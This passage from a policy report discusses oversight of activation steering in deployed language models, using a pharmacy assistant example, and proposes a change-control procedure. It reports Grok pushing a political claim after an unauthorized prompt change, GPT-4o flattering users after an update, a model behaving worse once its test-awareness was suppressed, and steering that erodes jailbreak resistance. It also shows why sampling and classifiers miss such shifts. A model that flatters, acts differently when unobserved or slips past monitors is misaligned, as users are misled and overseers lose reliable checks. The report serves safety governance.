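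Schnurr also points out that the test of substantial modification compares a change with what the original assessment covered. A general-purpose assistant has never had such an assessment, so there is nothing to compare the change with. The Act also does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to notify the original provider, so if a customer steered a system into unsafe behavior, the provider might learn of it only from the news.

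### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more developed rules for software that keeps changing. If a change could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer normally has to submit the changed device for review. As in the EU's definition, the effect of the change matters more than the method, so a new steering vector or prompt could trigger review.

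Since 2022, US law has also allowed device manufacturers to get planned changes approved in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, the procedure for making and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, a manufacturer that follows the procedure can make those changes without a new submission. The FDA finalized its guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024. It deals at length with retraining, so a manufacturer who wanted to use steering would have to adapt the guidance.

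The EU has a narrower version of the same idea. For high-risk systems that continue to learn in use, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider planned for it in the initial assessment. Both approaches allow frequent updates but still require testing. They also give the manufacturer a reason to consider side effects before it has to make a change quickly.

An assistant that only repeats general information from leaflets is probably not a medical device in the US either. The pharmacy could still write a change plan using the FDA's three headings.

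### How companies use steering

The best-documented use of steering by a large developer is in tests before release. Anthropic's researchers examined whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well only because it could tell that it was being tested. They suppressed the activations associated with that recognition, and in some tests the steered model behaved worse. In later tests of a Mythos model, amplifying vectors for negative emotions made the model take fewer destructive actions with its tools. Anthropic used these vectors for research and did not present them as part of the product.

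The best-known public demonstration is Golden Gate Claude. For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which it had amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model brought the bridge into nearly every conversation and sometimes claimed to be the bridge. Users knew about the change because it was the point of the demonstration. Golden Gate Claude showed that a large developer could serve a steered model to the public, but it is weak evidence that any developer does so routinely.

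ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* describes one of the smaller demonstrations that followed, a website where visitors enter a concept, such as "Existentialism", and then talk to a model steered toward it. When steered toward expense management, the model connected any subject to reconciling receipts.

Some companies sell steering for live systems. Rotascale's product page, *Steer*, advertises instant changes with "no fine-tuning, no redeployment". Rotalabs' *Steering vectors runtime control* offers a software package for open-weight models and describes it as production-ready, but warns that strong steering makes the output incoherent. Neither page identifies a customer who uses steering in a live system.

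No large developer has publicly stated that it steers the activations of the model its ordinary customers use. The closest evidence from a major developer is Anthropic's limited trial of a steering interface, which was for interested outside developers. The lack of public statements is weaker evidence of absence than it would be for a feature with a visible effect, because outsiders can't easily distinguish a steered model from a fine-tuned one. But there are also practical reasons to believe that large developers don't steer these models, since they can train them directly and the software that serves models to many users still handles steering poorly.

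### Grok's system prompt

There is no known case of steering going wrong in ordinary use, so the closest comparison is a change to a prompt. Early on May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Grok began to raise claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including some about baseball. xAI later said that the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It also said that the change was unauthorized and had bypassed the company's review process for prompts.

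No test before release could have prevented this, and a checksum of the weights would still have matched, because the model was the same as the day before. The failure was in access control, since xAI required reviews of prompt changes but its systems let a person deploy a change without one.

Users discovered the problem within hours, mainly because Grok's replies were public and absurd. Some also got Grok to state that it had been instructed to treat the claims as real. A steering vector might leave neither clue. A subtle push toward one brand of painkiller would look much less strange than a digression about South Africa, and the prompt would contain no instruction for the model to repeat.

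xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a team to monitor answers around the clock. Two months later Grok posted antisemitic messages on X for about 16 hours. xAI attributed these to another change outside the underlying model, which had brought back old instructions. Publishing prompts and assigning people to watch the answers evidently did not ensure that someone tested each change before users saw it.

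### The GPT-4o update

The second incident involved a change to the weights that went through the normal review. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users excessively, endorsed bad ideas and validated anger and doubts. OpenAI later explained that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

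Before OpenAI released the update, automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behavior felt slightly off. But OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and it decided to release the update based on the evaluation results and user data.

This case weakens the assumption that a change to the weights is safer because it goes through review. Review helps only if the tests cover the behavior that changed and someone has the authority to stop the release when an expert's impression conflicts with the scores. A steering vector could pass the same review and fail in the same way. Siu and colleagues found that steering toward harmful answers tended to increase sycophancy, which gives the pharmacy some empirical reason to worry about such a failure.

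Late on April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. The next day it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The runtime change was the faster remedy. An operator who banned such changes, or required weeks of review for each, would have left users with the faulty model for longer.

### The case that there is a gap

People who worry about steering can point out that it is fast, needs little compute, cannot be detected by inspecting the weights, and is poorly tested under new conditions. Some of these claims are stronger than others.

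Steering is much faster than a full training run, but not much faster than other small changes. An engineer can put a new prompt into service in seconds, and a server that supports LoRA can load a new adapter almost as quickly. A fast change can still be tested. The jailbreak test would cost the pharmacy about $8, as calculated earlier, and the engineers could have the results the same day. The danger is that nothing requires them to wait for those results before deploying the change.

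The small amount of computation steering needs matters mainly because laws use computation as the test for which changes receive scrutiny. The factor of 600 million in the pharmacy's case means that any threshold low enough to catch a vector would also catch practically every use of a model. Lowering the threshold from a third to a thousandth would make no difference. To cover steering, a regulator would need a trigger based on effects.

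Activation steering is invisible to anyone who inspects only the weights. An auditor with access to the server can look for the code that adds the steering vector, so oversight depends on which records the operator keeps and whom it lets in. Operators often keep versions of their prompts and models because they need them to fix faults. They can easily omit a vector stored in a settings file, particularly if the engineers think of it as a setting and the compliance officer has never heard of it.

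The lack of tests under changed conditions is the best reason for concern. An engineer who followed usual research practice would have missed the loss of jailbreak resistance that Goyal and Daumé III found. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards, but operators who fine-tune at least expect to evaluate the new model.

### The case that existing oversight is enough

The main reply is that prompts already pose the same problem. This is right legally, since none of the checks in the table is looser for a vector than for a prompt. A prompt can also do public damage without any change to the model, as the Grok incident confirmed.

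System prompts are easier to review than steering vectors. A manager can object to an instruction in a new prompt but can't evaluate a list of 4,096 numbers by reading it. A safety-trained model may also refuse a prompt's instruction to help with something harmful, whereas a vector can directly change the activations that lead to refusal. The existence of uncontrolled prompts is therefore a good reason to adopt one procedure for both rather than exempting vectors.

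Another reply is that output monitoring applies whatever the cause of a bad answer. Anthropic's classifiers examine conversations as they happen, and a classifier can block an answer about sedating a relative whether a prompt, a fine-tune or a steering vector produced it. This is a real protection, but it may not reveal that anything has changed.

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant has 10,000 conversations a day, and one of them contains a harmful request with a jailbreak. At the rates in Goyal and Daumé III's worst test result, the original model would give a harmful answer 45% of the time and the steered model 75%. The table compares three ways of detecting the difference.

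| Method | Original model | Steered model |
|---|---|---|
| Staff read a random 1% of conversations | One harmful answer found every 222 days | One every 133 days |
| A classifier checks every answer, catching 90% of harmful ones and wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest | About 10.4 alarms a day | About 10.7 alarms a day |
| Engineers run 2,500 jailbreak prompts before release | 1,125 harmful answers | 1,875 harmful answers |

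Someone reading random answers from the steered model would need more than four months, on average, to find a harmful one. The classifier would stop nine out of ten harmful answers, but the rise in alarms would be far too small to notice. Running the jailbreak prompts before release would reveal the problem at once. The traffic and classifier figures are invented, and a system under heavy attack would produce clearer signals, but monitoring still can't replace testing for rare and serious faults.

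Monitoring can also lose accuracy when the model changes. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to set its alarm thresholds afterwards. An update improves the first system and stays within its approved plan, but the second then receives scores outside the range on which it was validated. Similarly, a filter that the pharmacy tuned on the old assistant's answers could be less accurate on the steered assistant's.

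The last reply, that an operator can undo steering at once, is correct. Steering can be undone more exactly than most changes, because setting its strength to zero restores the original model. By comparison, OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o. But the operator has to discover the fault first, which took hours for Grok and days for GPT-4o, even with huge numbers of users who complained in public. In the pharmacy example, it could take months. Switching off the vector also doesn't correct the answers customers have already received, so the pharmacy would need logs that show who talked to the steered version.

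Rules based on new models and training compute miss nearly all small changes to deployed systems, whether or not they involve steering. Steering widens this gap somewhat, because people can't read a vector and rarely test one properly. Since there is no evidence of widespread use, a special law on steering vectors would be premature. It would make more sense for operators to control every change that affects a deployed system's behavior, whatever the technique.

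### A change procedure for the pharmacy

No existing rule prescribes a procedure for the pharmacy's vector, but the pharmacy could use parts of several. The table separates those parts from this report's own proposals.

| Step | What the pharmacy does | Borrowed from existing rules | Proposed here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Records the purpose, the expected risks and the permitted range of settings | FDA change plans and the EU's exemption for planned changes | Applying them to a steering vector |
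| Test | Compares the changed assistant with the original, using limits set in advance | The test procedure in an FDA plan | The particular tests and limits |
| Approve | Gets a decision from someone who did not build the vector | Separate risk roles in the EU Code of Practice | Approval by a pharmacist and a compliance officer |
| Log | Records the full configuration and every later change | EU documentation duties for high-risk systems | A signed record that includes vectors and prompts |
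| Release | Starts with 1% of conversations, then 10%, then all | – | The whole step |
| Expire | Switches the vector off on a fixed date unless someone renews it | – | The whole step |

The plan should allow some adjustment. For instance, it could permit steering strengths between −0.3 and −0.5 at layer 13, for messages in the app only. The engineers would test both ends of the range and a point in the middle. They could then change the strength within that range without a new approval. Steering at a different layer, more strongly or on the website would need a new plan.

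The tests should include harmless questions in customers' current slang, plain harmful requests, harmful requests with jailbreaks, and dosage questions whose answers a pharmacist can check. Some should come late in long conversations. The engineers should run all the tests with the system prompt that the assistant will use.

For the jailbreak test, a reasonable limit might be a drop of 0.05 in the safety score. With 2,500 independent prompts, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 0.03. Goyal and Daumé III's prompts reuse the same 25 jailbreak texts, so the real uncertainty is larger, and the engineers should repeat the test with jailbreaks they haven't used before. On Llama 3.1 8B, all five methods Goyal and Daumé III tested lowered the score by at least 0.19, so none would pass. The pharmacy would have to try a prompt, steer only some messages or add another safeguard,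 and then rerun the test on the complete system.

The pharmacy could base its approval process on the Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that developers can use to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a developer of a model with systemic risk must assign: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In a pharmacy, individual staff could take these on. The head of the engineering team could own the risk, a pharmacist could check the answers, the compliance officer could confirm that the tests took place, and a director could oversee all three. Most importantly, the engineer who built the vector shouldn't be able to approve it alone.

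The log should contain the complete steering record described earlier, the test results, and the names of those who approved the change. It should also link each conversation to the configuration in use at the time, so that the pharmacy could find the affected customers if a fault were discovered.

Steering makes a staged release easy, because a hook can apply different steering to different customers at the same time. At 10,000 conversations a day, releasing a change to 1% of traffic covers 700 conversations in a week. That is enough to reveal common faults, such as garbled answers or continued refusals, but rare ones could be missed. If a given fault appears in none of the 700 conversations, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 700, or 0.4%. If there is one jailbroken request per 10,000 conversations, the stage would most likely include none, so passing it can't make up for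 a failed jailbreak test.

The vector should expire after perhaps 90 days, and immediately if the pharmacy changes the model or the system prompt. The hook would then set the strength to zero until someone repeated the tests. The assistant would go back to refusing some harmless questions, which would annoy customers but is safer than running an outdated vector indefinitely.

Renewal is also a good time to check for gradual damage. Schnurr suggests that regulators consider periodic checks on whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification, but notes the extra burden. The pharmacy can do this with little extra work by always comparing the assistant with the original model. If it compared each version only with the previous one, five successive changes could each lower the safety score by 0.04 and pass, for a total loss of 0.20.

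The same procedure should apply to new prompts and LoRAs, with less paperwork for small changes. A corrected spelling mistake in the system prompt doesn't need a pharmacist's approval, but it can still go through the automated tests, which cost a few dollars. A vector meant only to change formatting should go through them too, because Xiong and colleagues' JSON vector made Llama 2 answer more harmful requests.

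Emergencies need an exception. Anyone on duty should be able to switch a vector off without permission. Switching one on, or adding an urgent instruction to the prompt as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, should require approval from two people, and the change should expire after 48 hours unless it passes the full tests by then.

Finally, the pharmacy should enforce the procedure in software, because xAI had a review process for prompts and someone bypassed it. The pharmacy's server could keep a list of checksums for approved prompts, adapters, vectors and settings, and load nothing else. Only the compliance officer's key could add to the list, so an engineer working alone could turn steering off but not on.
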